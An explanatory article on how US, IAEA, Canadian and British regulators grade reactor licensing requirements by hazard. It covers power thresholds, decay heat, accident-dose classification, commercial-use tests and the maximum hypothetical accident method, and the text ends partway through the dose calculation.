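# Graded licensing of nuclear reactors, from research reactors to microreactors

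## What a reactor licence requires and what can be scaled

Graded licensing, which regulators usually call the graded approach, means matching the depth of a nuclear regulator's analysis, review and oversight to a reactor's hazard and complexity. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. In 2025 the NRC regulated 94 commercial power reactors and 29 research and test reactors (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025, *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*). Power reactors make electricity, while research and test reactors provide radiation that scientists use to study materials, make medical isotopes and train students.

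Reactors vary enormously in power. Idaho State University's teaching reactor in Pocatello may run at no more than 5 watts, about what an LED bulb draws, according to the university's *Facilities* page. Students generally operate it, after a training course and an NRC exam. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors* puts the heat output of a typical commercial power reactor at 3,000 megawatts, which is 600 million times as much. The world's 250 research reactors together produce little more power than one such reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Research Reactors*.

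The university still needs a licence, just as the utility does. Its licence dates from October 1967, according to the NRC's *Idaho State University* entry. The NRC renewed it for 20 years in 2006 (*Facility Operating License No. R-110*, 2006), with 31 pages of technical specifications, the limits within which the reactor must operate. The renewed licence also required the university to follow an emergency plan. NRC inspectors spent three days at the reactor in the summer of 2020, and the NRC issued its *Routine Inspection Report No. 05000284/2020202* with a notice of violation.

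### What can go wrong in a reactor

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms with neutrons. Each split frees more neutrons, which split more atoms, and leaves lighter fragments called fission products. Most of these are radioactive, and they are the main thing a reactor could release that would harm people outside it. Their quantity grows with the reactor's power and running time. In ordinary solid fuel, a metal cladding seals them in. Adams notes in *The Application of a Graded Approach*, a paper from inside the NRC, that liquid fuel lacks this barrier and that gaseous fission products readily leave the solution during normal operation, so the designer has to contain them some other way.

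Fission products also keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. In a reactor that has been running for a long time, this decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of operating power just after shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. A 3,000-megawatt reactor would therefore produce about 200 megawatts at first and perhaps 15 megawatts the next day, easily enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. The reactor in Pocatello would produce a third of a watt just after shutdown. The NRC can therefore tell the public that research reactors need little or no cooling for short periods after shutdown. This is true of most research reactors but less certain for the largest. Adams writes that from about 2 megawatts upward, depending on the design, air alone may not keep the fuel cool enough once the water is gone.

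A sudden rise in power is a different kind of accident. Operators keep the chain reaction in balance with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Anything that tips the balance upward adds reactivity, and if enough is added quickly, power can climb faster than a person can respond. Adams gives the example of someone dropping a fuel element or a block of graphite into a large water-filled hole in the core of a running reactor, causing a jump in power that breaks the cladding. A reactor's licensed power is a poor guide to this danger because it limits only steady output. The size of a surge depends on how much reactivity can enter, how fast, and how strongly the core damps the surge as it heats up. According to the NRC, every research and test reactor it licenses has a built-in feature that brings power down before it reaches an unacceptable level. Someone still has to show that this feature works,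 even if the reactor's licensed power is low.

### Hazard, risk and dose

A facility's hazard is the harm it could cause if its protections failed, however unlikely that failure is. Its risk also takes into account how likely each possible harm is. A large power station with excellent safety systems is a high hazard but may be a low risk. Slides from NRC staff link hazard and risk to a reactor's power and complexity. Higher power means a larger source term (the amount and kind of radioactive material an accident would release, and when) and so worse consequences. A more complex design makes an accident more likely to start.

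It is not fully settled whether hazard or risk should drive the grading. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that writes the standards many national regulators adopt, uses both. The IAEA's 2023 guide *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements* defines grading by the risks of a research reactor, but the formal requirement it quotes a few pages later ties the effort to the "potential hazard of the facility". The choice makes no difference for a 5-watt reactor, but it matters a great deal for a design with a sizeable stock of fission products and strong claimed protections. Grading by hazard would ease the requirements on such a design only a little, while grading by risk would ease them a lot, provided the protections work as claimed. Commercial microreactors may well be designs of this kind, and in May 2026 the NRC proposed a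 separate licensing rule for them, Part 57.

Regulators express the harm to a person as a dose. The American unit is the rem, equal to 10 millisieverts in the units that most other countries use. NRC rules often state it as total effective dose equivalent (TEDE), which adds the dose from radiation striking the body from outside to the dose from material breathed in or swallowed. Some everyday figures help:

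| Exposure | Approximate dose |
|---|---|
| One chest X-ray | 0.01 rem |
| A year of natural background radiation in the US | 0.3 rem |
| A year of all sources, average US resident | 0.6 rem |
| One CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis | 1 rem |

Radiation sickness begins at around 100 rem received in a short time, and several hundred rem can kill. Regulators licensing small reactors argue over far lower accident doses. *The Effective Application of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Code of Conduct* (Adams, 2019) describes a draft rule that would have reserved the research-reactor class for facilities whose worst analysed accident gives a member of the public 1 rem or less, about the dose from one CT scan.

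### The applicant makes the case

An applicant for a reactor licence must supply evidence that the reactor is safe enough, and the NRC can refuse the licence without proving that the reactor is dangerous. Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now in the U.S. Code's *License applications* section, requires the applicant to state the amount, kind and source of the nuclear material, the place of use, the specific characteristics of the facility, and any other information the NRC needs to make its safety finding. Under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant carries the burden of proof at a hearing unless the presiding officer orders otherwise, so a gap in the evidence counts against the applicant. The U.S. Code also allows the NRC to revoke a licence over a material false statement in the application.

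The applicant writes a safety analysis report, which describes the reactor and examines its possible accidents. NRC staff then review the report and, as Adams describes, prepare their own safety evaluation.

A reactor usually needs two approvals, a construction permit and later an operating licence. The leading case on how they relate is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In January 1956 a company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, then a new type that produces more fuel than it consumes, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's expert committee on reactor safeguards reported that it lacked the information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without public hazard. Ponangi and Lutz recount that the Commission withheld this report from its congressional oversight committee and from the governor of Michigan.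 The Commission issued a provisional construction permit in August 1956, and three labour unions contested it.

Everyone agreed that the Commission had to make a definite finding of safety before the reactor ran. The unions persuaded the appeals court that the Commission had to be just as sure before it allowed construction, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. For the construction permit, the Commission needed reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at that site without undue risk. It could wait until the operating licence to make the definitive finding on the final design. The depth of proof required therefore already varied between the stages of licensing a single reactor.

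A regulator may find it hard to refuse a finished plant on which a company has spent a fortune. The Commission replied that the company had been "on notice since before the first shovel of dirt was moved", and the Court declined to assume that the Commission would later abuse its powers. These are legal answers to a worry about how institutions behave. Congress took that worry more seriously, and in 1957 it required public hearings on construction permits and publication of the safety reports. Applicants for power reactors can now also seek a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The NRC has issued 14 of these, according to Ponangi and Lutz.

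Oversight continues once the reactor is running. According to the NRC's *Non-Power Facilities* page, the agency inspects operating research and test reactors every one or two years, depending on their power, and licenses each operator individually. An operator's licence lasts six years, with regular tests during that time. The NRC's authority over the site ends only when it terminates the reactor's licence and releases the land.

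### The standard stays and the proof changes

Under section 182a, before a reactor of any size may operate, the Commission must find that its operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The section sets no numerical standard for adequate protection, and the U.S. Supreme Court read the Act as leaving the Commission to set out by regulation what public safety requires.

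Limits can differ between reactors even when the standard is fixed. When Adams wrote his paper on grading, research reactors had to meet much lower limits than power stations on the dose the public could receive in an accident. In exchange, universities had more freedom to choose where to put them. Many are on campuses, some inside engineering buildings.

The amount and kind of proof behind the finding can vary. A reviewer needs to do more work on a core that depends on pumps than on one that water cools by natural circulation. The operator of a very small reactor can assume a crude and exaggerated accident, calculate the dose, and still land far below the limit, so a refined model would add nothing. An operator whose results come closer to the limit has to justify each assumption. In section 182b of the Atomic Energy Act, Congress required the expert committee on reactor safeguards to review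 every commercial power reactor and every test reactor, but a research reactor only when the Commission refers one to it. Research reactors also get less day-to-day oversight, and none has a permanently stationed NRC inspector.

A safety case accepted on lighter proof can also become outdated. The IAEA recommends that operators carry out periodic safety reviews, but operators of American research reactors do not. Adams argues that the NRC secures adequate protection by other means, including inspections, event reports, annual reports and licence renewal reviews, and he cites a visiting IAEA team that agreed in 2010. Yet the NRC staff's own assessment in 2014 found that licensees did not have to update their safety analysis reports between renewals, which came every 20 years, and that most reports did not reflect changes made in the meantime. The staff gave themselves 2 out of 3 on this point.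 They raised the mark to 3 in 2017 because they had proposed a rule requiring updates every five years, although that rule was still a draft before the Commission in 2019.

### Grading is not exemption

Grading adjusts how much work is needed to meet a safety requirement, whereas an exemption removes the requirement. All the IAEA's safety requirements apply to every type of research reactor and "cannot be waived". Under the IAEA's method, the regulator or operator first places the whole facility in a category of high, medium or low potential hazard. They then decide, for each requirement, how rigorous the analysis should be, how often to test equipment, who must approve changes and how closely to supervise the activity. They must justify any reduction in this work. They may use expert judgement, but the experts must document it and submit it for review.

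Emergency planning requirements, for example, can be scaled to a reactor's power. A 100-watt reactor must have an emergency plan. But according to Adams, its owner, unlike the owner of a reactor above 2 megawatts, does not need an emergency organisation that can work around the clock for a long period.

American practice follows the IAEA's principle less neatly. Research and test reactors are wholly exempt from the General Design Criteria, a set of minimum design rules that the NRC wrote for water-cooled power plants. Their licensing is still graded, however, because the applicant must show that doses to staff and the public stay within limits in normal operation and in accidents. Department of Energy reactors and military reactors that the President designates need no NRC licence at all. Ponangi and Lutz stress that the Department of Energy applies internal safety standards in place of an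 NRC licence. Unlike a lightly regulated reactor that the NRC licenses, these reactors have no NRC finding of adequate protection.

### "Minimum" regulation and its limits

The second statutory idea behind the American regime is in section 104c of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers reactors useful for research and development. It directs the Commission to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as it finds will let it meet its obligations under the Act to "protect the health and safety of the public" and support national defence and security, and will also allow "widespread and diverse research and development".

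Under the section's conditions, the minimum is the least regulation with which the Commission can still do its job, and the Commission judges how much that is. This makes the minimum a floor as well as a ceiling, but quoting only the first phrase makes the section sound like an instruction to regulate lightly. NRC staff read the minimum as a floor too. The NRC's *The Application of Minimum Regulation to Research and Test Reactors* (2017) calls protection of the public "paramount" and says that what counts as the minimum becomes stricter as risk increases. On that reading, a 20-megawatt test reactor and a 5-watt teaching reactor both receive minimum regulation, but the test reactor is regulated much more strictly.

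The case of the breeder reactor near Detroit lends this reading some support. The company's permit came under section 104b, a neighbouring provision that then covered research and development meant to demonstrate that a type of reactor had practical value for industry and commerce. Its wording about minimum regulation was very similar. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted that wording and still held that the Commission would have to make a positive finding of adequate protection before the reactor ran. The Court was ruling on when the finding had to be made, not on the meaning of "minimum", so the case is not direct authority. It does show that a provision calling for minimum regulation and a required finding of adequate protection could both apply to a large and novel reactor.

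The wording also reflects the period when it was written. In their history of the Atomic Energy Commission's early regulation, Mazuzan and Walker describe how the agency tried to secure adequate protection without imposing rules that would hold back a young industry. It had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress separated those jobs in 1974 but kept the direction on research reactors.

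A reactor qualifies for section 104c based on its purpose rather than its hazard. In 2019 Congress loosened the test to attract private money. A research facility may now sell services and energy, as long as these sales recover no more than 75 percent of its annual costs and energy sales alone recover no more than 50 percent. A company that relies on electricity sales for its income cannot meet that condition. It must normally apply under section 103, the commercial provision, for which staff slides from the NRC (2019) list additional licensing requirements. Two reactors with the same core and the same worst possible accident can therefore be subject to different instructions from Congress if one is run as a business.

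## Sorting reactors by power, design and use

The NRC classifies a reactor before deciding how much proof to ask for. A power reactor is classed as a power reactor however small it is. The NRC classifies other reactors by whether the owner runs them mainly for research or mainly as a business, and by whether they are hazardous enough to count as test reactors, which NRC rules call testing facilities. For more than 60 years, the line between research and test reactors depended mostly on thermal power, the heat a reactor produces. Since 29 January 2025, it has depended mostly on the dose a member of the public could receive in an accident.

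### The limits of 1958

The definition of a testing facility entered the regulations in 1958. Under this definition, a non-power reactor was a testing facility, or test reactor, if it produced more than 10 megawatts of heat. The limit was 1 megawatt if the reactor had liquid fuel, a circulating loop through the core for experiments on fuel, or an experimental space in the core with a cross-section of more than 16 square inches. All other non-power reactors were research reactors.

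The only test reactor now operating in the United States belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory in Maryland. Its power of 20 megawatts was alone enough to qualify it as a test reactor. The University of Missouri's reactor in Columbia is licensed for exactly 10 megawatts, so it was classed as a research reactor. The research class therefore ranged from 5 watts to 10 megawatts.

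Adams writes in *The Application of a Graded Approach* that the historical record does not clearly show why the regulators chose these figures. He thinks the 10-megawatt limit had to do with the doses that would follow if a significant amount of fuel failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), the rule that replaced both limits, states that the technical basis for each "is not explicitly documented".

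The reasons for the three design features are easier to reconstruct. Liquid fuel gives off radioactive gases that solid fuel would mostly hold in. A fuel loop is a small, separate cooling circuit that carries coolant past a sample of fuel inside the core. Adams calls it a complex facility and considers it more likely to release fission products than a small fuelled experiment, because the fuel in the loop is being tested.

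The limit on experimental space guards against an accident in which someone drops a fuel element or a graphite block into a water-filled hole in the core. Adams reports two guesses about the origin of the 16-square-inch figure. It may have come from the graphite blocks used in these reactors, which are 4 inches square, or from a common type of fuel element, which is 3 inches square.

The graphite block matches the number better. Its cross-section is exactly 16 square inches, so a square hole must be larger than that to admit it with any clearance. A fuel element 3 inches across would fit through a hole of 12 square inches, which the rule allowed. Area is also only a rough guide to what will fit, since a slot 2 inches wide and 9 inches long exceeds the limit but is too narrow for either object.

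The drop from 10 megawatts to 1 is harder to defend as a measure of risk. Leaking gas, a failed fuel experiment and a sudden surge in power are different accidents, and there is no obvious reason why the possibility of each should make a reactor ten times as worrying. The drafters seem to have wanted a simple way to say that power alone could be misleading.

### Decay heat and the 2-megawatt line

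American practice also divides research reactors at 2 megawatts, and here the physical reason is clearer. According to Adams, the line reflects the stock of fission products and their decay heat. A standard approximation for decay heat, known as the Way–Wigner formula after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, is:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before it stopped, T is how long it ran and t is the time since it stopped, with both times in seconds. The first term in the brackets falls as the fission products decay. The second corrects for the reactor's limited running time, which restricts how large a stock of fission products it built up.

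Take a reactor that has run at constant power for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, and then stopped an hour ago, or 3,600 seconds. The first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference is 0.163, and multiplying by 0.0622 gives 0.0101, or about 1 percent. The percentage is the same for every reactor with that history, but the amount of heat is not:

| Operating power | Heat after 1 minute | Heat after 1 hour | Heat after 1 day |
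|---|---|---|---|
| 5 watts | 0.13 watts | 0.05 watts | 0.02 watts |
| 20 kilowatts | 510 watts | 200 watts | 90 watts |
| 1 megawatt | 25 kilowatts | 10 kilowatts | 4.4 kilowatts |
| 2 megawatts | 51 kilowatts | 20 kilowatts | 9 kilowatts |
| 20 megawatts | 510 kilowatts | 200 kilowatts | 90 kilowatts |
| 3,000 megawatts | 76 megawatts | 30 megawatts | 13 megawatts |

A 10-kilowatt reactor produces as much heat as a few electric kettles. It would warm a pool holding 50 tonnes of water by less than a fifth of a degree Celsius in an hour, so the operator has plenty of time to act. A 30-megawatt reactor would boil away about 48 tonnes of water an hour if the water were already at boiling point, so its core needs a continuous supply of water or another way to remove the heat.

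The formula is only good for rough estimates. Textbooks usually apply it from about ten seconds to about 100 days after shutdown and warn that it can be wrong by as much as a factor of two. It fails at the moment of shutdown, when the first term becomes infinite. It assumes constant power and leaves out the heat from heavy elements such as neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It also gives an amount of heat, not a temperature. Whether the fuel survives depends on its shape, cladding and surroundings, so a safety analysis needs a more detailed calculation.

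The formula also shows that reactors with the same licensed power can produce very different amounts of decay heat, depending on how long they have run. One hour after shutdown, a 1-megawatt university reactor would produce about 4 kilowatts if it had run for a single eight-hour day, compared with 10 kilowatts if it had run continuously for a year. A day after shutdown, the gap is proportionally much wider, at roughly 0.4 kilowatts against 4.4.

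The 2-megawatt line is a cautious screen for reactors that need emergency cooling if they lose their water. NRC staff looked at 26 reactors whose cores sit in pools or tanks of water and found that 24 needed no emergency core cooling, even after long running at full power. The other two needed it only for a limited time after shutdown, until air cooling was enough. Adams lists four research reactors at 2 megawatts or more, so the line appears to catch some that could manage without such a system. His second reason for the line is that reactors of this size can make the materials placed in them strongly radioactive.

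The NRC still uses the 2-megawatt line to decide how often to inspect a reactor, and since 2009 it has used it to decide how fully to review a licence renewal. Adams's list includes a reactor in Rhode Island with a licensed power of exactly 2 megawatts, which the NRC groups differently for different purposes. It counts as a larger reactor for inspections, because that group starts "at or above" 2 megawatts, but as a smaller one for emergency planning, because the top group in the NRC's guidance covers only reactors above 2 megawatts.

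### From power to accident dose

NIST asked the NRC to abandon the 10-megawatt limit, which it called "arbitrary", and to classify reactors by the results of their accident analyses. NIST owned the only operating test reactor, so it had an obvious interest in the decision. The NRC nevertheless agreed that power limits did not accurately represent the risk of a particular reactor, because they take no account of the safety features in its design or the barriers that must fail before radioactive material can escape.

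Under *§ 50.2 Definitions* in the current Code of Federal Regulations, a non-power reactor is a testing facility if its analysed accident doses exceed 1 rem, the lowest projected dose at which the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends sheltering or evacuation. A 15-megawatt reactor with strong barriers can now be a research reactor, while a 5-megawatt reactor with weak barriers may be a testing facility. The definition no longer includes the three design features from 1958, but the analysis must still cover the accidents they represented.

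The Commission can also classify a reactor as a testing facility, regardless of its calculated dose, if it decides that the design, operation or use, and the associated risk, justify doing so. This covers hazards that the dose calculation handles badly or that nobody thought of when writing the rule. It also means that an applicant with a calculated dose of 0.8 rem cannot be completely sure of its reactor's class.

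Sorting reactors by accident dose is harder than sorting them by power. A reactor's power is listed on its licence, but its accident dose takes a long calculation, so an applicant may have to do much of the safety analysis before it knows which class its reactor is in. The applicant's assumptions about the accident can also decide the result, so NRC reviewers have to check them carefully.

The dose also depends on where people are. It is calculated for anyone outside the area the operator controls, and it usually falls with distance. Two identical reactors could therefore fall into different classes if one stood on a crowded campus and the other in the middle of a large fenced site. That makes sense if the class is meant to express the danger to the public, but it is awkward for a manufacturer that wants to sell the same reactor to many customers and tell each in advance what the licence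 will involve.

The choice of class now matters more because the 2024 rule also allows research reactors to hold licences with no expiry date, while test reactors still have fixed terms.

### Research reactor or business

The commercial-use test is separate from the dose test and is based on how the owner spends money. Under the old regulation, a reactor useful for research became a commercial facility if more than half of the annual cost of owning and running it went on producing things for sale or selling services. Spending on research, education and training did not count towards that half.

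Congress has changed this test twice. In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, replaced the 2019 condition on cost recovery. The limits stayed at 75 percent overall and 50 percent for energy, but they now apply to the costs devoted to sales, not the income from them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facities* (2026) brought the agency's regulation into line on 24 April 2026. Until then the regulation had kept its old 50 percent limit, which conflicted with the statute.

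A reactor's class can depend on whether the rule measures what the owner spends on commercial services or what it earns from them. Suppose a reactor costs $10 million a year to own and run, and the owner spends $4 million of that irradiating silicon for electronics firms, which pay $8 million for the service. The owner recovers 80 percent of its costs through sales, which was too much for a research licence under the 2019 condition. Under the current condition it qualifies easily, because it devotes only 40 percent of its costs to sales. An owner that spent $8 million on the same service and earned only $3 million would have passed the 2019 test but would fail the current one.

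The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.22 Class 103 licenses; for commercial and industrial facilities* (2026) requires a commercial licence if more than half of the annual costs go to selling energy, even when the share for all sales is below the general limit of 75 percent.

Adams says that commercial research reactors present a higher level of risk than non-commercial ones. This is partly plausible, because a business has a reason to run its reactor around the clock and, as the decay-heat example shows, continuous running builds up fission products. But a university could run its reactor just as hard for research, and a company might run one for only a few hours a week. The share of costs devoted to sales is therefore a poor guide to how severe the worst accident could be or how likely it is.

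The test makes more sense as a way to decide who should get the light regulation that Congress intended for research under section 104c. A commercial applicant must go through a hearing and a review by the expert committee on reactor safeguards, among other requirements. So far the looser test has had little practical effect. When Adams wrote, every research reactor had a non-commercial licence. The NRC did not expect its 2026 rule to bring in any new applicants for research licences, and it estimated the total savings at about $44,000.

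### Sorting by judgement

The IAEA's method uses no fixed limits. Its first step places a reactor in one of three hazard categories according to how far the harm from an accident could reach. The potential hazard is high if the reactor has significant potential to harm people off the site, medium if the harm could reach other parts of the site but go no further, and low if it could not spread beyond the reactor hall and connected experimental areas.

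The IAEA gives some guidance on how power relates to hazard. Its medium-hazard category includes reactors of "up to a few megawatts", and its low-hazard category includes reactors that need no system to remove heat. A typical 1-megawatt university reactor would probably be a medium hazard, and NIST's 20-megawatt reactor would probably be a high one. The University of Missouri's 10-megawatt reactor is harder to place by power alone, because reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether 10 is still "a few".

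The reviewers would then consider 11 factors. Several concern what the reactor contains: its power, its potential source term, the amount and enrichment of its nuclear material, the type of fuel, and the coolant and other materials around the core. Others concern what could start an accident or make it worse, such as high-pressure systems, flammable materials, and how much reactivity could enter the core and how quickly. The reviewers would also consider how well the building could hold in a release, the experiments, the site and its neighbours, and how easily someone could rearrange the reactor.

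This list covers all the American concerns of 1958. Liquid fuel comes under the type of fuel, a fuel loop under experimental devices, and a large water hole under reactivity. The list also includes containment and the nearness of people, which the 1958 definition left out. It gives the factors no weights, so reviewers have to decide whether a good containment building makes up for a difficult fuel.

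The IAEA's approach differs most from a set of classes in its second step. Reviewers take the safety requirements one at a time and ask what would happen if a particular component or procedure failed. In a 1-megawatt pool reactor, for example, they might demand frequent tests of the control rods that stop the chain reaction but accept much less for a pump whose failure would only let the pool warm slowly. Under a system of classes, both items could face the same level of scrutiny because they belong to the same reactor. The IAEA also tells reviewers to consider how mature the technology is, what operating experience exists and what stage of its life the reactor has reached.

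The IAEA forbids waiving requirements and also limits what can be graded. The operator must identify every item important to safety and classify it by its function and safety significance. Grading must also preserve the reactor's safety functions and operating limits, and must not expose workers, the public or the environment to undue radiation hazards. For example, a low-hazard reactor can have a shorter analysis of its shutdown system, but the system must still be able to shut the reactor down.

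The IAEA wrote the guide mainly for conventional research reactors of up to several tens of megawatts, and warns that fast reactors and reactors with high-pressure loops may need more guidance. The guide excludes homogeneous reactors, in which the fuel is uniformly mixed with the material that slows the neutrons, as when uranium is dissolved in water. It therefore does not formally apply to the 5-watt reactor in Pocatello, which has solid homogeneous fuel and is one of the least hazardous reactors in the United States.

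### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada comes closer to the IAEA's approach. Its regulations put every fission reactor, from a university reactor to a large power station, in the same legal class. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) then adjusts the depth of its review to the risk. Its policy describes grading as a way to meet requirements, not to relax them.

The clearest example is the SLOWPOKE-2, a 20-kilowatt research reactor that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited designed for universities and laboratories. The Canadian regulator has allowed its owners to run it unattended if they monitor it remotely. This permission depends on the physics of the design. The core has so little spare reactivity that even fully withdrawing the control rod causes only a limited power surge, which subsides as the water warms. Natural circulation carries away the heat. An hour after shutdown from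 a year at full power, the core would give off about 200 watts.

Power alone would not justify this permission, because another 20-kilowatt reactor might have enough spare reactivity for a dangerous power surge. American rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever any reactor is running, even at 5 watts. The Canadian regulator was able to relax such a duty, but only after studying how one design behaves when things go wrong. It could then reuse that work because several institutions bought the same reactor.

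The United Kingdom has a single system of nuclear site licences, run by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and every licence contains the same 36 standard conditions. Operators of large power stations hold these licences, and so did Imperial College London for its 100-kilowatt teaching and research reactor, which closed in 2012. Most of the conditions require the licence holder to make adequate arrangements for something, such as training or maintenance, without specifying the details. Arrangements for a small reactor can therefore be much simpler than those for a power station and still be adequate.

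British law also requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In principle, this means that sites with smaller hazards need to do less. But someone has to decide when an operator has done enough, and inspectors have more to fear from accepting too little than from asking for too much.

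In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton published the final report of its review of the British system, with 47 recommendations. The taskforce blamed excessive caution and overlapping regulators for much of the cost and delay of nuclear projects, and it asked for clearer guidance on what counts as proportionate. It focused mainly on large infrastructure and defence projects rather than university reactors, but its findings suggest that a legal duty to be proportionate does not guarantee proportionate decisions.

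### Predictability against fit

Owners of small reactors have the most to gain from fixed limits. NRC staff found that some low-power reactors have a single part-time employee, while the larger ones have four or five full-time staff. A part-time employee can check a reactor's power against a fixed limit in a minute, but might need months, or a paid consultant, to prepare a documented argument about 11 factors.

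The NRC's trouble with licence renewals also supports the use of power limits. For years it had no explicit rules on what a research reactor's renewal review should cover, so it began by treating each renewal like a new application. Missing information and repeated questions slowed the reviews, and a backlog built up. In 2009 the Commission told its staff to grade the reviews by risk. They did this partly by setting a limit of 2 megawatts, below which a reactor got a limited review instead of a full one. The NRC says that the new process made the reviews quicker. The staff also narrowed the review to the subjects that mattered most for safety, so the power limit does not explain all of the improvement.

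A fixed power limit is harder to justify when the reactors it sorts differ more in design. Many small American reactors are of a few familiar types with solid fuel in a pool of water, and among these, power is a fair guide to the stock of fission products. It is a worse guide for a group that includes liquid-fuelled, fast and gas-cooled reactors. A list of special features can help, as it did in 1958, but it can cover only the hazards its drafters already know about.

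Limits also affect how people behave. An owner who wants to stay in the lighter class may ask for exactly 10 megawatts, and one facing a dose limit may refine the calculation until the result is below 1 rem. Adams's list includes six reactors at exactly 1 megawatt, where the stricter rule on design features did not yet apply. The list alone doesn't show that owners chose this power to avoid the rule, because 1 megawatt was also a convenient size for standard designs.

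Judgement can fit the hazard better, but the people exercising it need time, knowledge of the design and enough independence to refuse a weak argument. It also favours applicants who can afford good experts. Detailed prescriptive rules, on the other hand, may prevent an operator from grading some requirements at all, the IAEA warns.

A simple power limit is good enough for a 5-watt reactor, because the decay heat is trivial and putting the reactor in the wrong class would do the public almost no harm. An individual analysis is worth the effort for a reactor of several megawatts or one with an unfamiliar fuel. American regulators have been moving in this direction. They keep the 2-megawatt line for routine matters such as inspection schedules, but for the more important choice between research and test reactors they use accident doses, with the authority to override them.

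Fixed limits are also hard to remove, particularly when nobody has recorded the reason for them. The NRC did not replace the 1958 figures in its safety rules until 2024. It had to keep the old definition of a research reactor in its fee exemptions, because in 1990 Congress had written a similar one into the law that exempts some government-owned reactors from annual fees. A reactor can therefore now be a research reactor under the safety rules but not under the fee exemptions.

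## Showing that the worst accident is tolerable

Since a research reactor's class now depends on its accident dose, its owner has to calculate that dose early. A reactor can go wrong in dozens of ways, and a power station's engineers follow many of them step by step, estimating how likely each step is. A university with one part-time reactor employee can hardly do the same. The NRC allows it to calculate the public's dose from a single assumed release, which must be worse than any that a realistic accident could cause. If the public could tolerate that release, it could also tolerate the smaller ones.

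The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this assumed event the maximum hypothetical accident. The method comes from its *Guidelines for Preparing and Reviewing Applications for the Licensing of Non-Power Reactors* (1996), which engineers usually call NUREG-1537. The NRC wrote *NUREG-1537, Part 1* (1996) for applicants and *NUREG-1537, Part 2* (1996) for its reviewers.

### One release in place of many

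The maximum hypothetical accident is usually a release of fission products from the reactor's fuel or from an experiment that contains fuel. The accident "need not be entirely credible". Reviewers concentrate on how the release develops and what dose it causes, and spend little time on how it began. An applicant who used a maximum credible accident, the worst one considered physically realistic, would also have to defend the accident's assumed cause. The NRC must choose between these two approaches again in Part 57.

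The applicant must still consider eight other groups of accidents listed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission: a sudden addition of reactivity, loss of coolant, loss of coolant flow, mishandled or faulty fuel, a failed experiment, loss of electrical power, external events such as earthquakes, and mishandled or faulty equipment. In each group, the applicant identifies the event with the worst consequences and analyses it in detail. The applicant may discuss how likely these events are but does not have to give numerical probabilities.

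Reviewers check that the fuel would stay intact if the coolant drained away or stopped flowing, if the power failed, or if a control rod or an experiment moved unexpectedly. After showing that the fuel would survive all this, the applicant assumes that some of it breaks anyway. This assumed accident is a valid upper bound only if the earlier analysis is correct. If a loss of water could melt ten fuel elements, a calculation for one broken element would not cover the worst accident.

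A good reason to leave out probabilities is that engineers estimate failure rates from experience with many similar machines, and some research reactors are the only one of their kind. But an owner who knows only the dose from the worst accident does not know which accidents are most likely, and so cannot tell where to spend limited time and money. Limiting the public's dose also does little to prevent accidents that mainly damage the reactor, like the one at NIST in 2021.

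### How the assumed accident changes with the fuel

Sixteen of the 31 reactors on Adams's list are TRIGAs, a General Atomics design fueled by a mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride in metal-clad rods. For a TRIGA, the NRC normally accepts the failure of one fuel element in air as the worst accident. The applicant assumes that the reactor has run continuously at full power for a long time and that someone has just lifted out the element that received the most neutrons. Its cladding fails, and the fission products that had collected in the gap between fuel and cladding escape at once. For the PULSTAR, a different design, the NRC has accepted the failure of three fuel assemblies.

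Other research reactors use flat plates of fuel. Below 2 megawatts, the applicant assumes that one plate in an assembly loses all the cladding on one face. At higher powers, the applicant has to assume that cooling fails or reactivity rises until some of the fuel melts. Adams notes that melting produces the larger release.

The MIT Nuclear Reactor Laboratory's *Safety Analysis Report for the MIT Research Reactor (MITR-III)* gives an example. An object falls into the core tank during refuelling and slips through the lower grid plate. When the operators start the pumps, the water carries the object up against the nozzle of the fuel element that contains the hottest plate, blocking that element's coolant. The cause of the accident hardly matters to reviewers, but specifying it limits the damage to one element, which determines the size of the release.

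For reactors at the bottom of the range, like the 5-watt one in Pocatello, the applicant assumes that someone puts extra nuclear material into an experimental space, causing a surge in power. The fuel does not fail, and in the NRC's sample wording only the staff receive a dose, measured in thousandths of a rem.

If the failure of a fuelled experiment would do more harm than a failure of the reactor's own fuel, that failure becomes the maximum hypothetical accident. The applicant must then assume that the experiment holds the largest amount of nuclear material that the licence allows.

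### Calculating the dose

Someone standing outside the building could inhale radioactive material from the passing cloud. The applicant calculates the resulting dose for each radioactive nuclide and adds up the results:

D = Σ A × F × (χ/Q) × B × K

A is the activity of the nuclide in the damaged fuel, in becquerels, or radioactive decays per second. F is the fraction that escapes. χ/Q is the concentration in the air that a person is exposed to for each unit of material released, so a smaller value means more dilution. B is the person's breathing rate, and K is the dose from each becquerel inhaled.

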